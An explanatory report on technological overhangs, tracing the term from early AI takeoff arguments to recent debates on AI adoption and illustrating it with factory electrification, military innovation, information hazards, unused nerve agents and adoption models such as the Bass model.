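# Technological overhangs: how a capability that is known but unused can suddenly spread

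## What is a technological overhang?

In May 2022 researchers added one sentence, "Let's think step by step", to the arithmetic problems they gave GPT-3, a language model from the AI company OpenAI. This raised its score on one set of problems from 17.7% to 78.7% without any change to the model.

A technological overhang is the gap between what people could do with the means available and what they actually do. For example, GPT-3 could already solve most of those problems, but its users had been getting fewer than one right answer in five. Because the means already exist, their use can rise suddenly without any new invention. This makes it harder to prepare for a technology, since people tend to judge what is coming by what others do now. The term comes from writing about AI and is still mostly used there, but the pattern applies to any workable method that goes unused, including methods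 that thieves or armies could use.

Whether a capability is available depends on who would use it. An intelligence agency can buy equipment and hire specialists that a street gang cannot, so the same technique may be an overhang for the agency but unavailable to the gang. Calling something an overhang also doesn't imply that using it would be good, since the term covers unused weapons as well as unused medical treatments.

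### Input, elicitation and adoption

Overhangs come in three kinds, which differ in what lies idle.

An input overhang builds up when an input improves while the technology that uses it does not. The land speed record is an example. Nobody set a new record between 1939 and 1947, and progress stayed slow until 1963, while engines got much better. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during the war, but only the armed forces had them at first, and private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and the record rose very fast over the next two years. This was the closest match found in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a 2023 search through several hundred graphs of technical progress. In AI, the input is computer chips, and the gap is usually called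 a "hardware overhang".

An elicitation overhang is an ability that an existing system has but that nobody has yet drawn out. The arithmetic result is one example. Kojima, Gu, Reid and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, gave GPT-3 the same questions with and without the extra sentence, which prompts the model to write out its working before it answers. On GSM8K, a second and harder collection of word problems, the sentence raised the score from 10.4% to 40.7%. More recently, the business-school professor Ethan Mollick asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for a film trailer for a forthcoming book. The model opened Blender, a complicated 3D animation program, built an animated scene, added voices and music, and delivered the film after 45 minutes. Mollick (2026), in *The Overhang*, admits he didn't know the model could operate Blender until it did.

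An adoption overhang exists when a method works and some people know about it, but most of those who could use it do not. In late 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, asked Anthropic's programming agent to write a simulation of predators and prey in a computer-generated landscape. The agent took about five minutes. A decade earlier, as a beginner, Clark had spent several weeks on a similar program. Many programmers already worked with AI this way, but by Clark's account in *Import AI 438* (2025), most other people were asking their AI systems everyday questions, such as how to keep a roast turkey moist.

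An elicitation overhang becomes an adoption overhang once someone finds the hidden ability and tells others. Before May 2022, hardly anyone knew what that one added sentence would do for GPT-3. Afterwards, anyone who had read the paper could type it, and the gap remained only because other people had not heard of it or had not bothered to use it. This is partly why writers on AI usually call both kinds "capability overhang". The distinction still matters to anyone trying to close a gap or keep it open, because finding an unknown ability takes experiments, while spreading a known one takes communication, money or training.

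### How the word changed its meaning

People who wrote about the long-term future of AI first used the word "overhang" for computing power. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) noted that processors ran at two billion steps a second while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, a ratio of twenty million to one. Nobody knew how to turn that speed into thought. If somebody found out, Yudkowsky expected "a huge, discontinuous jolt". In the same essay, he also applied the word to experimental data that scientists have gathered but don't use efficiently, so the broader sense existed almost from the start, though few readers adopted it.

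Two years later Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman developed the idea into an argument about timing, which Sandberg set out in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). The argument assumes that an AI's power depends on how much hardware its owners can give it, because more hardware lets them run more copies, or faster ones. If hardware is what holds AI back, the first human-level system will appear as soon as the largest affordable computer can run it. It will need that whole computer, leaving no room for more copies, so growth from there can go only as fast as new machines arrive. If software is what holds AI back, computers will keep improving for years after they are good enough, while researchers look for the missing insight. By the time they find it, hardware will be far cheaper than it needs to be, and the owners will be able to run many copies at once.

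If the price of computing halves every *T* years, and the software comes *d* years after the hardware was ready for it, the budget that would have run one system when the hardware was ready can now run 2^(*d*/*T*) of them. With a halving every two years and a delay of twenty years, that is 2^10, or about a thousand systems. Sandberg concluded that human-level AI would probably arrive gradually if it came early and suddenly if it came late, and that it is hard to argue coherently that it would come both late and smoothly.

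Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon called the idea "computing overhang" in their 2012 paper *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. Muehlhauser and the philosopher Nick Bostrom then explained it to a wider public in *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), which describes a scenario in which the algorithms for general intelligence prove "fiendishly difficult" while computers keep getting cheaper. Once the algorithms exist, copies of the AI soon outnumber people. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published the same year, made the term standard. According to a reading group's summary, *Superintelligence 27*, one of the book's later chapters links faster progress in hardware to a larger overhang and so to a faster "intelligence explosion", the runaway process in which AI systems improve AI systems.

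In the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, a member of that reading group also raised a good objection, asking whether there should be any overhang at all, since developers would already have used the spare resources while their systems were still below human level. Another answered that the ability to use a resource may arrive in one step. For example, a system gets nothing from a library until it can read, and then it can use all of it. Outside AI too, people normally use a valuable resource gradually, so a large overhang can form only if something stops them. That obstacle is a bottleneck, which in this report means the one missing condition (a belief, a skill, enough money, a part, a motive) that keeps a capability unused.

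Work from 2008 to 2014 treated the bottleneck as an undiscovered algorithm, but by 2020 it had become a belief about what was possible. *Are we in an AI overhang?* (Jones, 2020) described a situation in which people have long been able to build a far more powerful AI and have not done it "because no-one's realised it's possible". GPT-3 had cost an estimated $5 million in computing and perhaps $10 million in staff. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together were spending something like $100 billion a year on research and equipment, and a model a hundred times larger would take about one per cent of that. OpenAI had published the method. One commenter asked why Google, where the underlying design was invented, had not already trained such a model in private. Another replied that OpenAI's rivals had the money and the chips and lacked only "the courage of their convictions". Neither commenter could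 see inside the companies. Overhangs are hard to identify for this reason, since a capability that looks unused to outsiders may be in use secretly.

Clark then applied the word to the finished model. On 28 November 2022, two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Clark's *Import AI 310* discussed a list of 137 "emergent" abilities, tasks at which small language models fail and larger ones abruptly succeed. They ranged from arithmetic to Swahili proverbs. Researchers knew about these abilities only because somebody had written a test for each one, and Clark asked what else the models could do that nobody had thought to test. It is reasonable to infer that models have other abilities, but nobody can count them until they are found. Three years later, after a study in which adding software around existing models made them much better at probing a computer network for flaws, Clark still called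 present-day systems "under-elicited and more powerful than they appear".

By 2026 the meaning of "overhang" had shifted again, towards what people do with AI. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines capability overhang as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them. One sign of this gap, it argues, is that the keenest customers use ChatGPT much more than others do. Mollick describes the overhang as the gap between what the models can do and what almost anyone does with them. The two definitions differ slightly, because a company might use AI all day and still get little value from it. OpenAI also sells the product it wants people to use more, and its definition makes every shortfall in benefit look like a shortfall in use, when some of it may come from the product.

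All these writers describe a stock of something useful that people don't fully use, and all expect that use could catch up quickly. They differ on what has to happen first. In the computing sense of 2008 to 2014, someone must still make a difficult discovery. Jones's companies needed only to change their minds and spend money. Clark's testers needed to try things, and Mollick's readers need to spend time with a program they already pay for. The gap is also easier to measure in some senses than in others, because chips can be counted but hidden abilities are discovered one at a time. Evidence for one kind of overhang is therefore weak evidence for another. For instance, the history of jet cars is little help in estimating how many untested abilities a language model has.

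### Three conditions

Many things can make the use of a technology shoot up, and people are quick to say afterwards that the potential was there all along. A surge counts as the release of an overhang only if it meets three conditions:

1. **Reach.** The people who took up the capability had the means within reach before the surge: they owned them, or could have got them at a price they could pay.
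2. **Motive.** Enough of those people had something to gain from using it.
3. **Pace.** Use then rose much faster than the underlying capability improved.

A technological overhang differs from a new invention in that people could already have used the capability before it spread. The shape of a progress graph isn't enough to tell the two apart. The capacity of optical cables, for example, grew along a steady trend, stalled, and then rose sharply until it was back on the trend, as it should when an overhang is released. But AI Impacts traced the stall to the cables themselves. Most new generations of cable had required one significant design change, while the fourth required three that worked only in combination. Until engineers had made all three, nobody could have built the better cable. Progress in particle accelerators also shows slow years followed by leaps, and those leaps also came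 from new designs.

The oldest use of the word may not meet the same condition. If human-level AI requires an algorithm that nobody has found, it is not within anyone's reach, however many chips are idle. The surge that Sandberg and Bostrom had in mind would then start with an invention, and the spare hardware, an input overhang, would only make the surge larger and faster. Jones's version meets the condition, because the method was public and the money was available. So does the jet car, though its overhang lasted about five years rather than twenty-four. Record-breaking stalled in 1939, but a private builder had little chance of buying a jet engine before about 1958.

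An overhang differs from ordinary diffusion in how quickly use spreads. Most useful things spread slowly. For example, a better way of pruning fruit trees might win over a few more growers each year as neighbours compare harvests. Growers are able to adopt the method from the beginning and have reason to, but the gap between what they could do and what they do closes too slowly to surprise anyone. To identify an overhang, one compares the growth in use with the improvement in the tool. If the number of users grows tenfold in a year, a tenfold improvement in the tool may explain it, but if the tool has barely changed, something else that was limiting its use must have changed. There is no sharp line between an overhang and ordinary diffusion, since even slow diffusion usually has a steep stretch in the middle, and the classification depends partly on how long a period one looks at.

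A small improvement can make a tool worth using for the first time, and the sudden spread that follows can look like an overhang. A burglar has no use for a lock-picking device that fails nine times in ten, but might use one that fails half the time. A slight engineering advance could therefore cause an enormous jump in burglaries. Whether this is an overhang depends again on whether the capability was already within reach. If the earlier device was not good enough, the burglars lacked the means until the improvement came, so there was no overhang. Cases in AI are often like this because new models come out every few months, and the methods for using them spread over the same period.

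Motive is the easiest of the three to take for granted. Very few people wanted the land speed record, for example. The most expensive record cars have cost tens of millions of dollars at most, and AI Impacts suggests that if the record had mattered more, somebody might have fitted a jet engine sooner and the record would have risen gradually instead of jumping. A gap that persists because hardly anyone cares about it is real, but it gives no reason to expect a rush to close it unless people gain a motive.

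ChatGPT is a mixed case under these conditions. OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3 since 2020, and ChatGPT, released in November 2022, ran on an improved descendant of it. People clearly had uses for it, and OpenAI recalls being "shocked by how quickly it was adopted". For programmers, who could have built a chat program on the older service, this looks like the release of an overhang. The general public had no convenient way to use that service, so for them ChatGPT was closer to a new product. The model had also improved. ChatGPT can fairly be described as a partial overhang, larger for programmers than for everyone else, and many real cases are similarly mixed.

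Observers can roughly check reach and motive in advance, but they can measure pace only once the surge has begun. Anyone who announces an overhang before then is therefore making a forecast, and some of these forecasts fail because of another obstacle that nobody had noticed while the first one was in place.

### What a disclosure gives away

News is one thing that can release an overhang. Suppose somebody learns how to take over a common make of office router remotely. The public might hear only that this is possible. They might also hear why it matters, for example that the router protects thousands of clinics and that a gang has already made money this way. A researcher might publish the method step by step, or somebody might release a program that carries out the attack for whoever runs it. These four degrees of disclosure (possibility, importance, method and tool) leave an attacker with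 progressively less to do, from rediscovering the technique to just downloading the program.

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) supplies most of the vocabulary for the risks at each degree. It defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and either does harm or enables someone to do it. Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by the form in which the information travels. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly germ or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. This category covers the method, and also the tool if a working program counts as information. It helps to keep the two separate here, because people who cannot follow a published method can still use a finished program.

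An idea hazard is the risk that a general idea creates when it spreads, even without details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance that "a suitably prepared developer requires". A demonstration can create the same risk without any explanation, because rivals who see it succeed learn that the attempt is not hopeless. Existence information is the knowledge that something can be done, without the method. The developer's preparation matters because existence information is most useful to people who have laboratories and skilled staff and were held back by doubt, and it may be useless to people without those resources.

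An attention hazard is the risk created by drawing attention to something already known. Publicity can add to the danger even when the facts are in print because, as Bostrom argues, a person who wants to do harm faces "a vast search task". There are countless methods, most of them poor, and no one could try them all. Anyone who singles out a few as especially potent has done part of the search for that person. Even talk of defence can have this effect. If officials speak constantly about protection against viruses, a hostile group may conclude that viruses are a more promising weapon than explosives. In the terms used above, publicity creates an attention hazard when there is an adoption overhang, because the method is already public and most potential users lack a reason to pick it out from everything else that is public.

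A single disclosure often covers several of the degrees. A news report of a successful attack usually shows both that the attack is possible and that it matters, and a released tool also reveals the method to anyone who can read the code. The effect of a disclosure depends on what its audience was missing. A skilled group that doubted the attack was possible may need only the report, while an unskilled group that has known for years that it was possible gains much more from the tool.

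Disclosure can still be right despite these risks. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* points out that an information hazard is a risk, judged before anyone knows the outcome, so the harm may never come. In a reply to a reader, its author adds that hazardous information can still be worth sharing when the benefits are larger. Disclosure also reaches the clinics with the vulnerable router, which won't know to replace it until somebody tells them it is unsafe.

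## Why do usable capabilities go unused?

A clinic that learns its router is unsafe may keep using it for another year because it has no money for a new one, nobody on staff who could install it, or a booking system that runs only on the old network. News removes only some bottlenecks, so how fast an overhang can close depends largely on which bottleneck has kept it open.

Eight bottlenecks cover most cases. People may not know that the capability exists, or may not believe that it works. They may be unable to afford it, lack the skill to use it, or lack something else it depends on. They may have to reorganise their work before it benefits them. Others could use it immediately but have no motive to, or a norm or the fear of retaliation restrains them. Different people can leave the same capability unused for different reasons, and removing one bottleneck often exposes another.

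### Knowledge and belief

Ignorance is the easiest bottleneck to remove, since one announcement can end it for everyone who hears it. But it can persist even among people who use a technology daily. Language models have learned a huge range of methods, from Bayesian reasoning to the Toyota production system, but Mollick finds that they tend not to mention them unless the user asks. People can't ask for a method they have never heard of. They need some general education, which takes longer than an announcement.

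Some capabilities go unused because people have heard of them but doubt them, as OpenAI's richer rivals seem to have done in 2020. A public demonstration can convince these doubters in a day, while argument may take years. The political scientist Michael Horowitz uses the term "demonstration point" for the moment when a first user's action makes the full potential of a military innovation reasonably well known. For the atomic bomb, this was the bombing of Hiroshima, according to the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* of Horowitz's work.

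### Money, skill and missing parts

Cost deters some users more than others, and a lower price, a loan or a subsidy can remove that obstacle. Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* quotes an 1891 lecture in which the engineer Louis Bell estimated that a workshop could buy five horsepower of electricity for the wages of the man who tended its steam engine. Large mills had less reason to switch because a big steam engine burned as little as 1.5 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, against seven to ten pounds for a small one. The young electric utilities also often could not supply a large mill at all. The prices of power and machinery usually fall over years, whereas the owner of a program can make it free in an afternoon.

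An organization can buy a technology and still benefit little from it because it lacks skilled workers. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb describe research on hospitals that installed electronic medical records in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*. Hospitals in cities with many health-IT workers were more likely to cut their costs, though only after several years. Hospitals without such workers nearby still had substantially higher costs and little benefit six years later.

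The same economists reinterpret a survey of 86,879 American business sites from the year 2000, which helps to separate the effects of skill and motive. Businesses in small towns were somewhat more likely than those in big cities to use email and web browsing, apparently because these tools took little expertise and were worth more to a firm far from its customers and suppliers. City businesses led in the complicated software that runs a company's internal operations, probably because they had better access to the specialists needed to install it.

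The need for skill can disappear overnight if someone packages that skill in a tool, such as a released program that takes over a router for anyone who runs it. Training a workforce takes longer.

Some capabilities also depend on a part that users can't supply, or can supply only at great expense. Electric motors need electricity, and a factory far from the power lines had to generate its own. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) found that North Carolina factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity than those more than 70 kilometres away. Factories between 30 and 70 kilometres away had no such advantage. Power companies took years to extend their lines, but a factory no longer had to generate its own electricity as soon as a line reached it.

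### Electric motors in factories

Reorganisation is the slowest bottleneck on the list, and the electric motor is the standard example. The economic historian Paul David made it famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, a 1990 paper for economists who wondered why computers had done so little for productivity. Light bulbs were on sale by 1879, and London and New York had generating stations by 1881. Yet according to History News Network's account of the paper, an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient.

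A steam-powered factory had one large engine. It turned shafts that ran the length of each floor under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains that the entire network turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and that a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

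The first factory owners to buy electric motors mostly put one where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Such a mill could use water power from miles away, but its machines stayed where they were and people worked as before. In 1891 an engineer, H. C. Spaulding, urged manufacturers to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. Manufacturers later gave every machine its own motor and removed the shafts. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and use lighter, single-storey buildings. Most of the benefit came from this new layout, which a factory built around a shaft could not easily adopt.

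Devine's figures show how long the change took across American manufacturing:

| Year | Electric motors | Steam engines | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 78% | 21% |
| 1899 | 5% | 81% | 13% |
| 1909 | 25% | 65% | 7% |
| 1919 | 53% | 39% | 3% |
| 1929 | 78% | 16% | 1% |

*Share of the total power capacity driving factory machinery. Steam turbines and internal combustion engines make up the remainder.*

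The productivity gains from electric motors came later than the motors themselves. For some three decades, manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, according to David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*. They argue that the delay occurred mainly because it was unprofitable to replace factories that still worked. An owner who pulled down a sound steam mill would have lost the rest of its useful life, so waiting was often sensible, even for someone who knew exactly what electricity could do.

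Damron's records of individual cotton mills support this account. Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 11% more per worker than mills that used none, while mills that had added electricity to their steam or water power showed no clear gain. New mills had nothing to rebuild, and after 1915 nearly all of them opened with electricity. Of the 136 that opened after 1919, only 19 opened without it. Three of these had bought an existing factory, and five were in towns where no other mill had electricity. The young southern industry overtook the older New England industry in its use of electricity. By 1929, cotton mills in North Carolina bought 77% of their power as electricity, compared with 41% in Massachusetts.

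Electricity prices and wages, as well as the need to reorganise, delayed factories' use of electric power. David and Wright note that the real price of electricity fell substantially only after 1914, as large regional power stations replaced small local ones. Wages also rose sharply once mass immigration from Europe stopped, which gave owners a new reason to save labour. A mill owner in 1890 therefore had much less available than one in 1920, and part of what looks like an unused capability was a technology still being built. Even where the means were available, use rose over decades, so this is ordinary diffusion under the pace condition.

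### Armed forces and the capacity to change

Armies and navies face the same difficulty and are less free to start afresh. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) argues that to adopt a new way of fighting, an armed force needs both the money to buy or build the technology and the capacity to change how it recruits, trains or operates. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. He judges the capacity to change by how broadly an organisation defines its purpose, how much it spends on experiments and how old it is, since he thinks organisations grow rigid with age.

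Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and reorganisation. After the Second World War the technology spread further than the practice of carrier warfare, and most countries preferred to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review, *The Diffusion of Military Power*. Nuclear weapons are very expensive, but a state can spread the expense over many years, and they require little reorganisation because even a crude bomb gives the state enormous power. Suicide bombing is cheap, but adopting it is very disruptive for a group with settled methods. Long-established groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never adopted it, while al-Qaeda did.

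The theory also predicts that expensive innovations tend to favour states that are already strong, while cheap ones threaten them, and that the more reorganisation an innovation requires, the longer its pioneer keeps the lead. Old equipment can also be a burden for states. When Britain launched the much more powerful dreadnought battleship, Germany had no large obsolete fleet to convert or abandon. After a period of inferiority, it gained ground on the Royal Navy, much as North Carolina's new mills did on those of Massachusetts.

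Critics object that a group may not use a method because it doesn't want to. Horowitz analysed data on 233 groups and found that younger ones were more likely to adopt suicide bombing. Gilli and Gilli (2015), in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, point out that 18 of the 41 adopters formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and may have formed with the tactic already in mind. When they controlled for how heavily armoured each group's enemy was, a rough measure of the incentive to use suicide attacks, the effect of age lost statistical significance in seven of nine tests. They accept that organisation limits the spread of other innovations, including military drones.

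The Yale reviewer adds that "organisational capital", Horowitz's name for the capacity to change, is so loosely defined that one may end up inferring it from the success it is supposed to explain. The same review cites North Korea, which built nuclear weapons with one of the world's poorest economies, and South Korea, which gave up its programme once the United States extended nuclear protection. Money and organisation seem to determine how hard adoption will be, but not who will attempt it. The theory is more convincing for carriers, which many navies might want and few can operate, than for suicide bombing, where capacity and desire are hard to distinguish.

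### No motive, or too much to fear

A missing motive can appear suddenly when a war breaks out, a price jumps or people see a first criminal profit. It can also take a long time to find. When electric drives were new, steam already had many markets to itself and electricity could hardly compete on energy costs, so "reasons had to be found" why electricity might be better (Wengenroth, 1993, *How They Won the Market*). Norms usually change slowly, but they can weaken fast if somebody breaks them openly and goes unpunished. Fear of retaliation lasts as long as the other side can hit back and the would-be user still has something to lose.

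Germany's nerve agents show how restraint can keep a finished weapon in storage. A chemist at IG Farben discovered the first, tabun, in 1936 while looking for insecticides. Germany began production in 1942 and had made roughly 12,000 tonnes by the end of the war. The Allies had no equivalent and did not recognise what Germany had until they captured shells in April 1945. Germany never used the weapon in battle, although it had the knowledge, money, skill and factories to do so.

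Deterrence is the usual explanation for why Germany did not use its nerve agents in the Second World War. In May 1942 Churchill warned that Britain would use gas on German cities if Germany used it against the Soviet Union, and in June 1943 Roosevelt promised retaliation in kind. According to post-war testimony, when Hitler asked about nerve agents in May 1943, the IG Farben director Otto Ambros replied that the Allies probably had them too and could make more. The Allies had no nerve agents, but they did have bombers and stocks of older poison gases.

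Other campaigns support this explanation. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Japan used it in China, and neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas. Germany, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States all held large stocks of older gases but did not use them against one another on a large scale.

Among the rival explanations for why Germany did not use gas in battle, the military ones are stronger. The German army depended on horses, which are hard to protect from gas, and an attacking army has to cross the ground it has poisoned. By 1944, when stocks were large, Germany had lost control of the air and with it the best means of delivery. Some writers point instead to Hitler's own gassing as a soldier in 1918, or to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of gas in war. These explanations are less convincing because the regime murdered enormous numbers of people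 with gas in its camps, though a government might observe a rule on the battlefield that it ignored elsewhere.

Deterrence is weakest as an explanation for the last months of the war, when German cities were already in ruins and some Nazi leaders urged using the gas. By then the shortage of aircraft and the reluctance of officers and officials probably mattered as much. Much of the evidence for that reluctance comes from men such as the armaments minister Albert Speer, who testified while on trial and had strong reasons to claim that they had urged restraint. Fear of retaliation looks like the main reason the gas went unused up to about 1944. Practical difficulties reinforced that fear and may later have replaced it as the main reason.

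### How OpenAI measured the gap

Horowitz has since compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine rather than to any one weapon. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), he adds that organisational decisions usually determine a technology's effect, and that those decisions were still at an early stage for AI. By January 2026, OpenAI was trying to measure how far the use of AI had fallen behind its capabilities.

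OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) measures depth of use by counting reasoning tokens, the short pieces of text a model produces while working towards an answer. Harder requests generally use more of them. To compare people with the same access, OpenAI counted only ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who all pay $20 a month and get the reasoning models automatically.

"Power users", those at the 95th percentile of subscribers, used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber. They used almost three times as many per message, so they also sent more messages. OpenAI's own employees averaged fifteen times as many tokens as the typical subscriber. Across more than 70 countries, the leading ones used three times as many per person as those at the bottom, and Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages.

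A twenty-dollar subscription takes a much larger share of income in Pakistan than in the Netherlands, so the Pakistanis who pay for it are likely to be unusually keen, as OpenAI concedes. The threefold gap compares differently selected groups of subscribers, so it is weak evidence about whole nations.

The sevenfold figure has a different weakness because it compares customers with one another rather than with what the model could do for them. If every subscriber doubled their use, the ratio would still be seven, although the overhang would have shrunk. OpenAI calls the measure an imperfect proxy because it does not capture the limit of what the tools can do, and argues that the true gap is larger.

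More tokens do not necessarily mean more value, either, since a muddled request may use as many as a useful one. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that the figures cannot show a gain in productivity, let alone that heavier use caused it, and that OpenAI can't see what people do with other companies' models. OpenAI cites a survey of 9,000 workers in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time, but their jobs may have been better suited to AI. OpenAI also reports that 19% of active users on its paid business plan had never tried data analysis, but heise online notes that some of them may have no data to analyse.

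OpenAI would also profit from closing the gap, though that doesn't make the numbers wrong. *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) presented the findings on the day OpenAI announced new offers to governments in education, health and other fields. George Osborne, a former British finance minister, runs the programme making those offers.

The Plus data show that access isn't enough. These subscribers had all paid for the same models, so neither price nor a missing product explains why some used them more than others. Some probably don't know what the tools can do, some lack the skill, some work in offices organized around other methods, and some have no need for more. Token counts don't distinguish these groups, and each would need a different remedy.

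### What can change in days

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the gap between what AI can do and how it is used to close slowly, whatever OpenAI does. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes between inventing AI methods, developing products, and deciding to adopt them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so rapid progress in the laboratory does not bring equally rapid change in hospitals or factories. Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative economic effects to take decades, as they did with electricity, because people and institutions adapt slowly.

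Narayanan and Kapoor's argument concerns the stage after people start using a tool, when an organisation changes how it works. ChatGPT's growth from a million users in 2022 to more than 800 million a week by January 2026 does not refute it, because people can open a chat window without rebuilding anything. The examples of the cotton mills and the hospitals support their argument about the later stage, but their timescale is less certain. AI systems may do some of the reorganising, which electric motors could never do, and new firms can build around AI from the start, as the new mills did with electricity. The argument also applies mainly to institutions, and gives little reason to expect delay from a person acting alone.

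People can come to believe in a capability within days, as news of it spreads, and can gain access by opening an account or downloading a program. Reorganising takes longer because people have to retrain, replace equipment and agree on new rules, even when everybody wants the result. A capability held back only by doubt or lack of access can therefore spread suddenly, and the first to use it will often be those with the least to reorganise. For example, a burglar who hears of a new lock-picking device can order one and use it the same week, while a landlord may have to find the money and workers to replace several thousand locks that it can open.

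## How does slow uptake turn into a rush?

A few burglars will buy the new lock-picking device on the first rumour, others will wait until it gets cheaper or until they know somebody who has used it, and some will never buy it. Whether these separate decisions lead to slow uptake or a rush depends on what each person is waiting for. In the simplest model, people weigh the cost against the expected gain and ignore one another. In a second model, they pick up the method from the news and from existing users. In a third, they wait until enough others have acted.

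### Weighing the cost against the odds

Suppose an actor adopts a method when the actor's estimate of the chance of success, multiplied by the gain from success, is greater than what the actor would give up by trying.

Take 1,000 actors who would each gain 200 from success and whose costs run evenly from 0 to 100. At first they all believe that the method works one time in ten. An attempt is then worth 0.1 × 200 = 20 to them, and the 200 actors with costs below 20 adopt it. The other three cases follow in the same way:

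| What changes | Believed chance | Value of an attempt | Range of costs | Adopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 20 | 0 to 100 | 200 |
| A public demonstration | 40% | 80 | 0 to 100 | 800 |
| A tool that halves all costs | 10% | 20 | 0 to 50 | 400 |
| Both | 40% | 80 | 0 to 50 | 1,000 |

The late joiners are the actors with the highest costs. The first 200 have low costs, usually because they already have the staff, equipment or practice. The demonstration attracts actors with costs between 20 and 80, and the last 200 join only when they also have the tool. If the capability is a weapon or a way of breaking into computers, most of these latecomers are weaker adversaries, meaning hostile actors with fewer resources and less skill than the leading ones. But cost here includes the risk of punishment, so a rich organisation with a lot to lose may join late too.

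The assumption that a tool halves everyone's costs is cautious. A program that made skill unnecessary might leave every actor with the same cost of 15. All 1,000 would then adopt the capability if they believed it had a 10% chance of working, even without a demonstration.

A demonstration and a tool can also add more adopters together than the sum of what each adds alone. Suppose the demonstration is less convincing and raises the believed chance to only 25%. Alone, the demonstration adds 300 adopters to the original 200, and the tool adds 200. Together they add 800, because an attempt is then worth 50 and nobody's cost is above that.

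When costs are evenly spread, the number of adopters rises in proportion to the believed chance, so only a large change in belief produces a rush. Real costs are more likely to bunch, since many actors may lack the same part or skill. If 100 actors have costs below 70 and the other 900 have costs between 70 and 80, raising the believed chance from 35% to 40% increases the number of adopters from 100 to 1,000.

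This model assumes that everyone shares one estimate of the odds and decides independently. It gives the number of adopters before and after a change, but not how long they take to act. The shared estimate can also be wrong. One spectacular success may convince people that a method works far more often than it does, and they may rush to use it until their own failures lower their estimate.

### Publicity and copying

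The standard model of the timing of adoption comes from marketing. *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (Bass, 1969) assumes that when a person first buys a product depends on how many people have already bought it. Bass tested the model on eleven kinds of durable household goods, and it gave good predictions of when sales would peak and how high.

Let *F* be the share of all eventual users who have adopted by time *t*. The speed of uptake is then

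*F*′(*t*) = (*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*)

The second bracket is the share of people who have not yet adopted, and the first is the rate at which they adopt. Part of that rate, the constant *p*, affects everyone equally, however many users there are. The other part, *qF*, grows with the number of users. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn call *p* the coefficient of external influence and *q* the coefficient of internal influence in *The Bass Model*. For an unused capability, *p* can stand for outside publicity, such as news reports, and *q* for copying from existing users.

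With *p* = 0.001 and *q* = 0.5, hardly anyone adopts at first, because publicity reaches only about one person in a thousand each period and there is nobody to copy. Once 10% have adopted, about 5% of the remaining people join each period, and once half have adopted, about 25% do. Total uptake is 2% after five periods, 23% after ten and 79% after fifteen.

The slow growth in users since the start caused the rush, without any outside change during those fifteen periods. The method did not improve, its price did not fall, and the news coverage stayed the same. Someone who noticed the rush in period ten might therefore look for a trigger in period nine and find nothing.

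As more people adopt, there are more users to copy but fewer people left to do the copying. Uptake is fastest when *F* = (*q* − *p*)/2*q*, which is just under half when *q* is much larger than *p*. This happens at time ln(*q*/*p*)/(*p* + *q*), and the speed at that point is (*p* + *q*)²/4*q*. These formulas make it possible to compare more publicity with more copying:

| | Starting case | Ten times the publicity | Twice the copying |
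|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| *q* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Period in which uptake peaks | 12.4 | 7.7 | 6.9 |
| Share of all actors adopting per period at the peak | 12.6% | 13.0% | 25.1% |
| Periods until 10% have adopted | 8.1 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Periods from 10% to 90% | 8.7 | 8.3 | 4.4 |

More publicity makes the rush start earlier but barely changes its shape. Twice as much copying makes it start earlier and rise twice as steeply. If the users are attackers, ten times the publicity shortens the defenders' quiet period by more than half, but once the attacks become common they spread at almost the same speed as before. Twice as much copying shortens both the quiet period and the spread that follows, so defenders who wait for clear signs of trouble have half as long to respond.

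A single burst of news has a similar effect to steady publicity. In the starting case, 5% of actors have adopted after 6.6 periods. If one report persuades 5% of them on the first day, and publicity then returns to its old level, the whole curve shifts 6.6 periods earlier and adoption peaks at period 5.8 instead of 12.4. The remaining actors adopt mostly by copying others.

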